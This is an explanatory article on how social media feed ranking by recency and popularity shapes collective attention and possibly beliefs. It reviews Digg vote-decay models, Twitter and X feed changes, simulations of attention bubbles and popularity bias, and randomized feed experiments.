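# Feed ranking by novelty and popularity: its effects on attention and beliefs

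## Feeds, ranking and limited attention

Feed ranking is the use of software to order posts on a social media platform. A platform such as Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) holds far more posts than any user could read, so the ranking software picks which ones each user sees and in what order. Early feeds showed the newest posts first, but most large platforms now start with the posts that a scoring system rates highest for each user. Since the 2000s, researchers have studied how much a post's age and popularity determine the attention it gets. It is harder to determine whether ranking also changes what people believe and whether it leaves society worse off.

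Herbert Simon set out the idea behind this research in a 1971 essay on how organisations should handle information, which Conversable Economist (2015) quotes at length. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, much as a growing population of rabbits uses up lettuce. As a result, "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and somebody has to allocate the attention available.

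Readers therefore bear most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the hours they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reprints another of Simon's examples, a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The office bought faster printers, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and staff could read all the output. On Simon's account, an information system helps only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

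Some filter is therefore unavoidable, and a ranked feed is one. Simon's argument doesn't establish which filter serves readers best, but it implies that every ranking puts some posts at a disadvantage, since moving one post up the screen pushes another down.

### Chronological and algorithmic feeds

A feed is the list of posts that a user sees on opening a platform. A chronological feed contains posts from the accounts that the user follows, newest first. An algorithmic feed contains posts that a scoring system selects and orders, often including posts from accounts that the user does not follow. Switching between them changes which posts appear as well as their order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, captured the first 100 posts that users would see under each setting on X. They found that the algorithmic feed added posts from unfollowed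 accounts, moved some posts up and hid others.

A newest-first feed also favours some accounts over others. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) includes a simple model of a chronological feed in which each followed account's chance of being seen is proportional to how much it posts, so an account that posts ten times a day gets ten times the visibility of one that posts once. What users see also depends on when they log in, because older posts are further down the feed.

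Much of the research uses data from Twitter, which has changed its feed several times, so the date of a study matters. Slate's *Twitter’s New Order* (2017) recounts that the service began as a way to send short status updates to friends by text message. A newest-first list suited that purpose. Later, people came to Twitter for news, opinions and jokes. Newcomers had to scroll through dozens of unrelated conversations to find anything good, and many left. Twitter grew from 200 million monthly users in December 2012 to only 319 million in early 2017.

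In February 2016 Twitter announced a partial remedy, an optional setting that put the tweets a person was most likely to care about at the top, with the rest below in the usual order. Longtime users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, but the ranked version soon became the default, and fewer than 2 percent of users opted out. The software scored every recent tweet from followed accounts for relevance. According to Slate, the inputs included the tweet's age, the reactions it had received, how it was performing compared with the author's other tweets, and how often the user engaged with that author. At first the scores affected only a small batch of tweets at the top.

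Twitter also kept a randomly chosen 1% of its users on the newest-first feed. Huszár and colleagues (2021) later used that group to measure amplification in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*. Amplification is the extra exposure that posts get under an algorithmic feed compared with a baseline, in this case the newest-first feed.

In September 2018 Twitter promised to restore a proper newest-first option, and in December it added a button for switching between the latest tweets and the top ones, as TechSpot's *Twitter relaunches reverse-chronological feed option on iOS* (2018) reported. In January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter made an algorithmic tab named "For you" the default. It then dropped that default, and according to Fortune (2023), the site would reopen on whichever tab the user had last open, "For you" or the chronological "Following".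 When Gauthier and colleagues recruited American users that summer, 76% of them were on the algorithmic feed.

Late in 2025, X also began to sort the Following tab with Grok, its built-in AI system, by "predicted engagement and relevance", as Social Media Today reported, and kept strict chronological order as an option. By February 2026, according to Roboin (2026), the tab had a default "Popular" setting, which left out some posts from followed accounts, and a "Most recent" setting, which showed them all. The Following feed in a 2023 experiment was chronological, but by early 2026 it was ranked unless the user changed a setting. Audits that measure amplification on X against the reverse-chronological Following feed, such as *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), therefore have a baseline that depends on the sort setting as well as the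 tab.

### Exposure, attention and engagement

Exposure means that a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user looks at it. Attention is the user's looking at the post and thinking about it, and is the scarce resource in Simon's argument. Engagement is what the platform records users doing with a post, such as likes, replies, reposts and time spent. Researchers can usually count engagement and sometimes exposure, but they mostly have to infer attention.

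Likes and replies are a less reliable measure of attention than they seem. Karl Deutsch, a political scientist who took part in the same 1971 session as Simon, described attention as a series of operations, which Caulfield lists: a person notices a target, keeps track of it, works out what it resembles, chooses a response, carries it out and learns from the result. A like or a reply is part of the fifth step, carrying out the response, and people often pay attention without reaching it. A Twitter spokesperson gave Slate the example of a commuter who never reacts to the local railway's service notices but stops scrolling to read them. This attention would show up in a measure of reading time but not in a count of likes.

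Slate's own reporter had a similar experience. The reporter followed several conservative pundits and valued reading their tweets, but rarely liked or shared one, and the pundits almost never appeared among the ranked tweets. One person's feed proves little about Twitter as a whole, but it illustrates how a ranking that relies heavily on visible reactions could misjudge what a user pays attention to. Such a ranking can also overestimate attention, since people repost articles they have not read.

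A post's popularity is the number of votes, reposts, likes or similar reactions it has already received. A like is engagement by the person who gives it, and it then adds to the popularity that everyone else sees.

Researchers use "novelty" to mean either recency or unfamiliarity, which is how far a post differs from what its reader has already seen. *Popularity, Novelty and Attention* (Wu and Huberman, 2008) uses the first sense, treating a story's novelty as decaying with each minute after it appears. Much later work starts from its model of attention. Deutsch had unfamiliarity in mind when listing strangers and "things that do not fit" among the things that people notice.

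*On Online Attention Dynamics*, a review of the field by Castaldo, Frasca and Venturini (2022), uses "novelty" in both senses within a few lines. It first cites the argument that repeating exactly what others have done rarely wins new attention, which concerns unfamiliarity. It then cites YouTube's developers on the importance of recommending "fresh" videos, meaning recently uploaded ones. News is often both recent and unfamiliar, but either property can occur without the other. A ten-year-old video that nobody in a group of friends has seen is unfamiliar to them but has no novelty in Wu and Huberman's sense, while the fortieth version of a joke, posted a minute ago, is familiar but very novel in that sense. Evidence that people share surprising claims more readily therefore doesn't test a model in which novelty measures only time.

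### From ranking to harm

The worry that feed ranking damages society depends on a chain with four links:

1. Ranking changes exposure.
2. Changed exposure changes attention.
3. Changed attention changes beliefs.
4. Changed beliefs do harm.

Each link between ranking, exposure, attention and belief needs its own evidence. Suppose somebody in a small town posts that the council is about to close the swimming pool. The post would reach 1,000 screens under a chronological feed and 3,000 under an algorithmic one. A researcher with access to the feed logs can show that ranking tripled the post's exposure. But most of the extra 2,000 people may scroll past, so the number who read the post rises only from 200 to 300. Of those 100 extra readers, 90 may have already heard the rumour at work or may distrust the account, leaving ten who change their minds about the pool.

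Feed logs don't contain the facts needed to judge whether changing those ten residents' minds does any harm. The residents are now correctly informed if the council does plan to close the pool. Otherwise they are mistaken, and the harm depends on whether they act on the belief, for example by cancelling their children's swimming lessons, or soon forget it.

Exposure would also have tripled if most of the extra viewers had read the post and believed it, so the tripling alone does not show how many did. Similarly, a survey that finds no change in beliefs does not show that exposure or attention stayed the same.

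### How experiments measure the effects

Comparing people who use different feeds is a poor way to test the effects of ranking, because people choose their feeds. Among participants recruited by Gauthier and colleagues, 63% of those on the chronological feed had a college education, compared with 56% of those on the algorithmic feed. More of the chronological-feed users also used X for hard news. Either difference could explain a gap in political opinions between the groups, even if ranking had no effect.

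Random assignment removes this problem because chance determines who gets which feed. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in education, age, politics and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce must come from the feed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned X users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

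Some participants in feed experiments switch back to the feed they prefer. An intention-to-treat estimate compares people by the feed researchers assigned them, whichever one they used. It includes those who switched because they may differ from those who stayed, so dropping them would undermine the randomisation. Including them usually makes the estimate somewhat smaller than the effect of using the feed. In the X experiment, about 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, so the reduction was modest.

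Surveys measure opinions and habits on scales with no natural unit, so researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people normally differ on the scale. Gauthier and colleagues moved some users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic feed. These users scored 0.14 SD higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who stayed on the chronological feed. If scores follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to just ahead of 56% of it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.03 to 0.25 SD.

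An experiment that assigns people feeds and then surveys their beliefs tests the first three links together. If beliefs change, all three links probably held. If they don't, any of the three could have failed, and only separate data on exposure and attention can show which.

### Three views

One view, which goes back to Wu and Huberman, is that the attention a post receives depends mainly on how new and popular it is. A second view, which Castaldo and colleagues support with a simulation, is that ranking distorts public attention by rewarding whatever is rising fastest, so that a few short-lived items crowd out the sustained attention that public debate needs. The third view, based on a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, is that ranking changes what people see and how much they engage with it but hardly changes what they believe.

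## The view that novelty and popularity govern attention

Wu and Huberman, of Hewlett-Packard's research laboratory in Palo Alto, held that the attention a large group gives to a news story follows regular laws. They thought a website could measure how fast stories spread and go stale, and use this to work out which order of stories would attract the most readers.

Newspaper editors mostly choose between novel and popular stories by rule of thumb and instinct. The announcement of Huberman's talk, *Social attention in the age of the web*, gives the example of an editor choosing between another piece on the presidential election, which everyone is excited about, and a story about a parrot that can do algebra, which nobody expects. A web editor can rearrange the page many times an hour and see which stories get the most attention.

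The parrot story appeals because it is unfamiliar, but the equations behind the talk measure novelty only by a story's age. According to *Hypertext '08* (2008), a listener's notes on a conference that year, an audience member asked Huberman whether novelty was just chronology. Huberman replied that an idea is novel if it is not repeated, which is a broader definition than the equations use.

### How votes grow and fade

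In *Novelty and Collective Attention*, Wu and Huberman (2007) analysed votes on Digg, a website whose members submitted links to news stories and voted for the ones they liked. New submissions went into a section called "Upcoming Stories". Those that collected enough votes in a short time moved to the front page, which showed the newest arrivals at the top. The study covered the votes of about a million users on the 29,864 stories that reached the front page in 2006.

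They began with word of mouth. If some fraction of the people who know a story pass it on each minute, its audience grows by a percentage and not by a fixed amount. Their equation for the number of votes N at minute t is:

N(t) = N(t−1) × (1 + r(t) X(t))

X(t) is a growth rate that varies at random around an average, and r(t) is the novelty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero. If the average growth rate is 10% a minute, then while r is still close to 1, a story with 50 votes gains about 5 in the next minute and one with 500 gains about 50, an effect called popularity reinforcement. Once r has fallen to 0.1, both stories grow at an average of 1% a minute.

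Repeated multiplication of this kind produces a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the vote counts follow a bell curve. This happens because taking logarithms turns the product of many random growth rates into a sum, and sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a bell curve. Digg's final vote counts fitted this pattern reasonably well. The typical front-page story received about 700 votes, roughly two-thirds of stories received between 360 and 1,350, and a few received far more. *What Stops Social Epidemics?* (2011) later reported a very similar distribution in another sample of Digg stories.

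Wu and Huberman also tracked 1,110 stories minute by minute for a day. They argued that, under their equation, the average logarithmic growth of the stories should rise in a fixed ratio with its variance, which measures how much growth differs between stories. Their 1,440 points did lie roughly on a straight line. But they made a mistake in the derivation. Multiplying a random quantity by r multiplies its variance by r squared, and they used r. The correct derivation gives a curve that gets steeper as novelty fades. The straight line is therefore evidence against the equation's treatment of random variation, but not against its account of average growth, which matters more for ranking.

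The novelty factor fell fastest at the start and was below 0.03 after three hours. The formula that Wu and Huberman fitted to it, with t in minutes, was:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 t^0.4)

This curve is a stretched exponential, which drops steeply at first and then flattens out more than an ordinary exponential. According to Zyga (2007), in *Researchers Study to Investigate Collective Attention*, individual stories tend to fade exponentially, each at its own rate, and averaging them gives the stretched shape. The rate depends on factors such as a story's topic and the time of day it reached the front page.

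Wu and Huberman put the half-life of novelty at 69 minutes, which is the time a story takes to get half of the total growth, measured in logarithms, that its novelty will give it. The novelty factor itself falls to half its starting value in about four minutes.

All these measurements treat votes as attention. Huberman's essay *Social Attention in the Age of the Web* looks at the intensity of signals such as visits, links and citations rather than at what goes on in an individual reader's mind. A vote is one such signal, though like other reactions it misses silent readers. Votes also have to come from people to measure their attention. Digg relaunched with an open beta on 14 January 2026, as TechSpot (2026) reported, and spammers arrived within hours. The site closed after two months. According to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*, its chief executive, Justin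 Mezzell, admitted that nobody could trust the votes and comments because of the bots.

### Three ways to order a page

In their 2008 paper, Wu and Huberman asked how a site should use these regularities. A story near the top of a page draws more attention than a similar one further down, so they added a position factor a(i) for each of the 15 slots on Digg's front page:

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + a(i) r(t) X(t))

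X(t) now averages 1, so a(i) is the growth rate of a brand-new story in slot i. To estimate it, they measured how fast the story in each slot gained votes over five minutes, the interval at which Digg refreshed the page. The 1,220 readings for the top slot gave a factor of 0.120, and those for the second slot gave 0.106, so a new story would gain about 12% a minute at the top and 10.6% one place lower. The average over all 15 slots was 0.08. Digg had already sorted the page by age, so these observations are weaker evidence of a position effect than experiments that deliberately move posts.

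The goal was to collect as many votes, and by extension clicks, as possible in a given period. Zyga quotes Huberman recommending the method to anyone "interested in maximizing the number of views of the portal". However, Huberman concedes in the essay that ranking by novelty or popularity may not maximise value to the user. Few people look beyond the first page of search results, so the items at the top become more popular, and more valuable ones may go unseen.

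The equation also has no term for a user's interests or whom they follow, so it can only produce one list for everyone, like Digg's front page.

Wu and Huberman compared three sorting rules. Newest-first sorts stories by age, as Digg did, and most-popular-first sorts them by votes. The third, which they called one-step-greedy, sorts them by votes multiplied by a novelty factor. This product is proportional to the number of votes a story should gain in the next few minutes, leaving aside the effect of its position on the page.

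The rules were tested in a simulation of Digg that began with 15 stories, each with one vote, and ran in five-minute steps. A new story with one vote arrived every 20 minutes on average, and the story ranked lowest at that point was permanently removed. Each rule ran for 100,000 steps, or almost a year of simulated time.

| Rule | Stories sorted by | Total votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Newest first | age | 514,315 |
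| Most popular first | N | 355 |
| One-step-greedy | N × r | 452,402 |

Sorting by popularity kept the same 15 stories on the page. After the first step, these original stories all had more than one vote, so every new story ranked last and dropped off immediately. The original stories then lost their novelty and stopped gaining votes. By the end, they had gained an average of about 24 votes each. Sorting by newest first produced a slightly lower average, about 21 votes, but about 25,000 stories appeared on the page.

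The freeze is partly due to how the simulation works. New stories had to compete for a slot without first building up votes, whereas submissions to the real Digg could gather votes in the Upcoming section. The simulated stories also didn't differ in quality. Any two stories of the same age in the same slot had the same expected growth rate, so a high vote count reflected only age, placement and luck. On a real site, sorting by popularity may also help readers find better stories, an advantage the simulation leaves out.

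### When popularity should come first

Newest-first won because novelty faded quickly on Digg. To find out what would happen on other sites, Wu and Huberman varied the exponent in the novelty curve, which they called β:

r(t) = exp(−0.4 t^β)

A lower β means slower decay, and Digg's was 0.4. When β was above 0.34, newest-first did much better than most-popular-first and slightly better than the greedy rule. When β was below 0.33, most-popular-first and the greedy rule both did much better than newest-first. Wu and Huberman put the change near 0.335 and compared it to a phase transition, such as water freezing.

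The best order for the page reverses between β = 0.33 and β = 0.34, even though the novelty curves for the two values are almost the same. After an hour, a story has about 21% of its novelty left if β is 0.33 and about 20% if β is 0.34.

The reason lies in what a site gives up by keeping an old story. Under newest-first, a story passes through all 15 slots in about 300 minutes, and then a new one takes its place. (In 2007 the two researchers had put a story's usual stay on the front page at only one to two hours.) Keeping the old story pays only if its remaining growth is worth more than a series of fresh starts. Wu and Huberman derived a rough condition for the two rules to tie:

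average a × (area under r(t) after minute 300) = log(T / 300)

T is the length, in minutes, of the period over which the site counts votes. For a period of 50,000 minutes, or about five weeks, the right-hand side is 5.1. The left-hand side is about 0.4 at Digg's β of 0.4 and about 11 at a β of 0.3. This small change in β has a large effect because both sides are logarithms. A gap of 5 between them means that one rule yields roughly 150 times as many votes as the other.

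The switch also depends on T, the period over which attention is counted. As T grows, the right-hand side rises while the left-hand side stays the same, so newest-first eventually becomes the better rule however slowly novelty decays, provided it follows a curve of this kind. At a β of 0.3, T would have to be about 30 years. If only the next five minutes count, the greedy rule is best by definition. The phase transition therefore results partly from the period the researchers chose. According to the notes in *Hypertext '08*, Huberman told the conference that such comparisons with physics were only a metaphor.

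### Weighing votes against age

Newest-first ignores votes and most-popular-first ignores age. The greedy rule uses both, and Wu and Huberman judged it the best of the three in general, although newest-first did better at Digg's settings. Sorting by N × r gives the same order as sorting by log N + log r, which puts equal weight on votes and novelty. They then tried a lower weight on votes:

0.6 log N + log r

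In the same simulation this index collected 556,444 votes, 8% more than newest-first and 23% more than the greedy rule.

A pair of stories shows how the weight changes the order. Story A has 100 votes and reached the front page 5 minutes ago. Story B has 400 votes and has been there for an hour. Digg's novelty curve and natural logarithms give these scores:

| Story | Votes (N) | Age | r | N × r | 0.6 log N + log r |
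| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 5 minutes | 0.467 | 47 | 2.00 |
| B | 400 | 60 minutes | 0.128 | 51 | 1.54 |

Moving from the second slot to the top one would bring A about 3.3 extra votes over the next five minutes and B about 3.6, so the greedy rule puts B first. But A still has most of its growth ahead. If both stories stayed on the page in average positions, each extra vote for A would turn into about nine and each extra vote for B into about four. Five minutes in the top slot would then eventually bring A about 30 extra votes and B about 14. The index with the lower weight on votes puts A first.

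For these two stories, the order flips when the weight on votes is about 0.93, so a weight of 0.95 puts B at the top and a weight of 0.90 puts A there. Wu and Huberman didn't derive the figure of 0.6 or claim that it was the best possible. They concluded that a site has to measure its decay rate very carefully, since a slight change can reverse the best order. *Deciding what to display* (2014) later treated the choice as a bandit problem, in which one repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs.

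### Do other sites follow the same laws?

A site could skip some of this measuring if the same laws held everywhere. Wu and Huberman claimed in 2007 that the speed of the decay depends on the medium but its mathematical form is universal.

Huberman's group soon found that the novelty factor on Twitter fell in proportion to 1/t instead of following a stretched exponential. *Trends in Social Media* (Asur, Huberman and colleagues, 2011) used 16.32 million tweets on 3,361 trending topics, phrases that Twitter listed on its main page because their use had suddenly risen. The growth in tweet counts was again roughly log-normal, and *Dynamics of Trends and Attention in Chinese Social Media* (2013) found the same on Sina Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter.

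This difference would affect the ranking advice. A story's votes level off under a stretched exponential, but under the 1/t decay that Asur and colleagues measured, a topic's total rises in a straight line, so one topic that trends for ten hours collects about as many tweets as ten similar topics that trend for an hour each. If a site's stories behaved this way, it would gain nothing by either replacing old stories or keeping them. Asur and colleagues suggested that the straight line comes from the trends list, because a steady share of the visitors who see a topic there tweet about it. They expected topics that spread without such a listing to speed up and then slow down. If so, the form of the decay depends on how the site displays its content.

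The log-normal pattern is also weaker evidence for novelty decay than it appears. In *Long Trend Dynamics in Social Media*, Wang and Huberman (2011) fitted the same 16.32 million posts with a model that has no novelty decay. In their model, a topic's growth rate varies randomly around a constant average, and the topic stops trending when the rate falls below a threshold. This model also fits log-normal counts, because multiplicative growth produces them with or without decay.

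Wang and Huberman also relaxed the assumption that all users are alike. They found that 17% of the posts came from people who had already posted on the same topic, and that topics with more repeat posting trended longer.

Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, estimated that the median tweet gets half of its impressions within about 80 minutes. This is close to Digg's half-life of 69 minutes, but the two figures measure different things. An impression is one showing of a tweet to a user, so the Twitter figure measures exposure, while the Digg figure is based on votes.

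*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) extended the comparison to Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum whose users are AI agents. Growth in a post's comments fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the post's age, with a fitted exponent of −1.23 compared with −1 on Twitter. The paper presents the match as evidence of universal mechanisms in both humans and AI agents. But the agents find posts by browsing communities and through algorithmic ranking, so the decay may only show that older posts are harder to find.

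### Fading interest or falling visibility?

The same ambiguity affects the original Digg data, because a story on the front page got older and moved down at the same time. Wu and Huberman acknowledged in 2007 that votes slowed for both reasons, but their novelty factor measured the combined slowdown. The half-life of 69 minutes was close to the time a story usually spent on the front page. They cited this as a sign that their figure was consistent with how Digg worked, but one would also expect it if votes slowed mainly because the story was leaving the page.

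In 2008 Wu and Huberman reused the same novelty curve and added position factors, so their model may double-count some of the loss from moving down the page. They argued that the effects of novelty and position can be separated because the curve also fitted growth rates within a single slot. But stories stayed in a slot for only about 20 minutes on average, so each slot covered a limited range of story ages.

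In *Attention and Visibility in an Information-Rich World*, Hodas and Lerman (2013) tried to separate the effect of a link's age from that of its visibility. They tracked 2,072 links on Twitter and looked only at users who had received a given link exactly once. Responses peaked about two minutes after the link arrived, roughly the time it takes to read a web page, then fell steeply as newer tweets pushed it down the screen. The link's age when it arrived made little difference, and users were about as likely to retweet a week-old link as a day-old one. Hodas and Lerman concluded that people pay more attention to recent content mainly because it is the easiest to find.

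Their evidence is weaker for the first few hours, when Digg's novelty curve falls most. The Twitter comparison covered links between one and ten days old. On Digg, they saw no novelty decay during a story's first 24 hours, but they called that evidence less clear and the period too short to be conclusive. Links that people still tweet after a week are also probably more appealing than most, which could hide some loss of interest. Even so, the Twitter result is hard to reconcile with a stretched exponential, under which a story would lose more than 99.9% of its novelty by the end of the first day and keep losing it after that.

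If visibility explains most of the slowdown in votes, the case for putting the newest stories first is weaker than the Digg simulation suggests. In Wu and Huberman's model, putting popular stories first works better when novelty decays slowly. An older story could also regain many of its lost votes if the site moved it up again. Digg's front page didn't test this, because it almost never put an old story at the top.

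## The view that ranking distorts public attention

Wu and Huberman looked for the page order that would get the most votes. Critics of such rankings object to that goal, because the order that draws the most reactions may leave the public worse informed. They argue that ranking shortens the attention each topic gets, rewards early popularity over quality and favours surprising falsehoods. These claims rest on different evidence, so one could be false even if the others are true.

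A recent statement of this view is *Social Physics* (Kertész, Barthelemy and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto published in October by 22 researchers who apply the methods of physics to human behaviour. They accept that novelty decay and popularity shape attention, but argue that recommendation algorithms act on these processes, "often accelerating burstiness and shortening attention spans by optimizing short-term engagement". They want researchers to treat the algorithms as part of the mechanism, not as neutral filters. However, they cite no study for the quoted claim, and they list weak evidence about causes among their field's failings.

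### Shorter attention to each topic

The main evidence that public attention has sped up comes from Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*. They used about 43 billion tweets to list the 50 most used hashtags worldwide in every hour from 2013 to 2016. The average time a hashtag spent on the list fell gradually from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016.

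Each average is the number of places on the list in a year divided by the number of different hashtags that filled them. A year has 438,000 places (50 in each of 8,760 hours), which were filled by 25,031 hashtags in 2013 and 36,703 in 2016. The averages therefore measure a hashtag's total time on the list over a year, not how long it stays each time. A hashtag that makes the list for an hour every Friday has a total of 52 hours.

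Daily use of the top hashtags also rose and fell more steeply each year, while the average peak stayed about the same. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found similar steepening in phrases from a century of books, four decades of US cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit comments. They found almost none in citations of scientific papers or visits to Wikipedia pages.

To explain the pattern, they adapted a model that ecologists use for species competing for food. Here the species are topics and the food is attention:

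dLᵢ/dt = r_p Lᵢ × (1 − r_c Yᵢ / K − c × total content on other topics)

Lᵢ is the current volume of content on topic i, and Yᵢ is the past content on it that the public still remembers. People imitate each other, so a topic grows in proportion to its size, at rate r_p. They also get bored with it, at a rate that depends on r_c, how fast they consume others' posts. Competition from other topics, with strength c, slows growth further. K sets how large a topic can become. A new topic takes off because nobody is bored with it yet, then saturates its audience and gives way to newer ones.

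For a single topic that nobody forgets, the equation has an exact solution. The peak height is K r_p / (2r_c), the time the topic takes to rise and fall is proportional to 1/r_p, and the total content it attracts is 2K/r_c. Doubling both rates therefore leaves the peak unchanged but halves the time and the total content.

Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues then simulated 300 competing topics. Raising both rates from 9 to 12, with everything else fixed, reproduced the changes on Twitter between 2013 and 2016. No other parameter could make the slopes steeper without also moving the peaks. They concluded that the main cause was growth in how much content people produce and consume. Twitter's own figures fit this account, since the weekly number of tweets containing a top-50 hashtag rose from two million in late 2013 to four million at the end of 2016.

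The model has no term for ranking, and the dates make ranking an unlikely main cause. Much of the data on books and films predates social media. Twitter's main feed showed the newest posts first until February 2016, after most of the study period had passed, although its trending topics list already promoted whatever was rising suddenly. A critic of ranking could reply that ranked feeds get people to read and post more, which would raise both rates in the model. The hashtag data can't separate that effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

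### How a trending signal produces boom and collapse

In *Junk News Bubbles*, Castaldo, Venturini and colleagues (2020) built a model in which the preference for rising items creates junk news bubbles, where items capture a large share of public attention but can't hold it for long. The definition covers true items as well as false ones. They argue that even a false claim can lead to useful debate if it stays in public view for long enough, such as the one painted on a bus during the Brexit campaign, that leaving the EU would free £350 million a week for the health service. An important true story, they argue, contributes little if the next one replaces it within hours.

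The model turns a 1988 theory by Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk, in which social problems compete for limited public attention, into a set of equations. A fixed number of items, 20 in the main simulation, share 100% of the available attention. Each round has four steps:

1. The model multiplies each item's latest change in share by a trending boost, α, and adds the result to the item's current share.
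2. It adds or subtracts a small random amount, which represents outside events and the item's own appeal.
3. An item whose share would fall below zero drops out, and a new item with no attention takes its place.
4. The model rescales all the shares so that they add up to 100% again.

The first two steps give this formula, where π is an item's share, p is its share before rescaling and ε is the random amount:

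pᵢ(t+1) = πᵢ(t) + α × (πᵢ(t) − πᵢ(t−1)) + εᵢ(t)

Suppose that α is 2 and one video's share rises from 4% to 5% while all its rivals lose ground. Without the random amounts, each gain is twice the one before, so the share climbs to 7%, 11%, 19%, 35% and 67%. The next gain would take it past 100%, so it stops there. Once the share stops rising, there is no gain left to boost. If random events then give a tenth of the attention to newcomers, the boost doubles each loss, and the video's share falls from 90% to 70%, then 30%, then zero. When several items are rising at once, they share the attention, so each one peaks lower.

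In this model, a story fades because it has no more attention to gain, even though its appeal does not decline with age. Wu and Huberman needed a novelty factor to make stories fade. The boost resembles their greedy rule, but it favors items based on the attention they have just gained instead of the attention they are expected to gain next.

When Castaldo and colleagues raised α, items had shorter lives and, up to a limit, rose and fell more steeply. More items passed through the arena, but a few held most of the attention at any given moment. Peaks also got higher in the model, whereas Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found stable peaks in the Twitter data, along with the faster turnover the model predicts. Because the volume of tweets with top hashtags doubled while the average peak stayed level, a typical peak probably took a smaller share of the total. A stronger trending boost should have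 increased that share.

Castaldo and colleagues also looked for the pattern on French YouTube. They recorded the hourly views of videos from about a thousand channels between December 2019 and March 2020 and analysed the 60 most active channels. Channels whose videos lost viewers quickly also tended to have their views concentrated on a few videos at a time. Individual videos from France Culture, a public radio station, rarely got more than 10% of the channel's views even in their best hour, but many kept drawing viewers for most of a week. Those from Sputnik France, a Russian state outlet, often got 20% or more and rarely kept drawing viewers beyond two or three days.

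This comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking, because all 60 channels were on the same platform. Publishing habits could explain much of the difference. Videos from France 24 and two other established broadcasters drew short-lived, concentrated attention like Sputnik's, which Castaldo and colleagues attribute to the broadcasters posting several videos a day. They call their equations a toy model that supports no firm claims about real attention. In their 2022 review, they added that researchers had done little to find out whether platforms cause the acceleration.

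### Early popularity and quality

All items in the junk news model are equally good, so it can't show whether ranking promotes worse items over better ones. In *How algorithmic popularity bias hinders or promotes quality*, Ciampaglia, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2018) simulated a market of 1,000 items with quality scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. They defined quality as how likely people are to choose an item when they can't see how popular it is.

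In each step of the simulation, someone picks one item. With probability β the choice follows popularity, and the chance of picking an item is proportional to 1/r^α, where r is its popularity rank. (This α is unrelated to the trending boost.) Otherwise the choice follows quality, and an item scoring 0.8 is twice as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.4. Ciampaglia and colleagues ran 100 million picks for each setting, repeated this 100 times and measured the average quality of the items picked.

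The average is two-thirds when every choice follows quality and one-half, no better than picking at random, when every choice follows popularity. A mixture of the two can raise the average above two-thirds. People who judge for themselves still choose many mediocre items, since an item of quality 0.9 attracts only 1.8 times as many picks as one of quality 0.5. A popularity ranking can pool their judgements and send extra picks to the items that are ahead.

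Whether it does so depends on α, which measures how strongly people focus on the top of the ranking:

| Focus on the top | Share of popularity-based picks going to the leader | Best value of β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (α = 0) | 0.1% | 0 |
| Moderate (α = 1) | 13% | about 0.3 |
| Extreme (α = 3) | 83% | 0 |

The shares in the middle column follow from the formula once the items have separate ranks. If people pay no attention to rank, popularity-based picks are random and only dilute the good choices. With extreme focus on rank, the first item picked will usually take the lead and keep it. At a β of 0.3, the leader would get about a quarter of all picks, while the best item would get about 0.14% from people choosing on quality. Some reliance on popularity helped only near the moderate setting, where better items had time to overtake lucky ones.

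Popularity bias helps only in a narrow range of conditions. In an earlier version of their work, Nematzadeh, Ciampaglia and colleagues (2017) ran a million picks per simulation and found that a little popularity bias helped even at an α of 3, but that benefit disappeared when they ran longer simulations. Both versions cite a 2017 paper by Qiu and colleagues, *Limited individual attention and online virality of low-quality information*, as partial support for their popularity rule. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted that paper in 2019 after Qiu and colleagues found errors in their analysis.

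The result is of limited use to either side because of how the model defines quality. A false or trivial story counts as high quality in this model if people find it irresistible before they know that it is popular, so a ranking could work perfectly in the model and still fill a feed with clickbait. But the simulation also gives critics no reason to reject popularity signals altogether. In *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2014) warned that sorting by popularity can magnify small early differences, but found that it showed people more appealing content than a random order did.

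Social influence can also weaken the link between quality and attention. In *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026) model a user's attention to a channel as depending on whether the user's contacts engaged with it, its share of all engagement, and its quality. They proved that if quality has no weight and influence can travel between any two users, one channel eventually gets all the attention. This could be any channel that starts with at least one supporter. If every channel has some quality and users give it weight, no monopoly is permanent. But when that weight is small, one channel can dominate for a long time before another replaces it.

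Lasting dominance and overly brief attention come from different ranking signals, although the two criticisms seem contradictory. Rewarding total popularity protects whatever is already ahead, as Wu and Huberman's most-popular-first rule did, while rewarding recent growth replaces the leaders quickly. A critic who blames one ranking for both problems therefore has to say which signal it uses, or apply the two claims to different things. For example, a feed could favour the same few accounts for years while each of their posts gets attention for only an afternoon.

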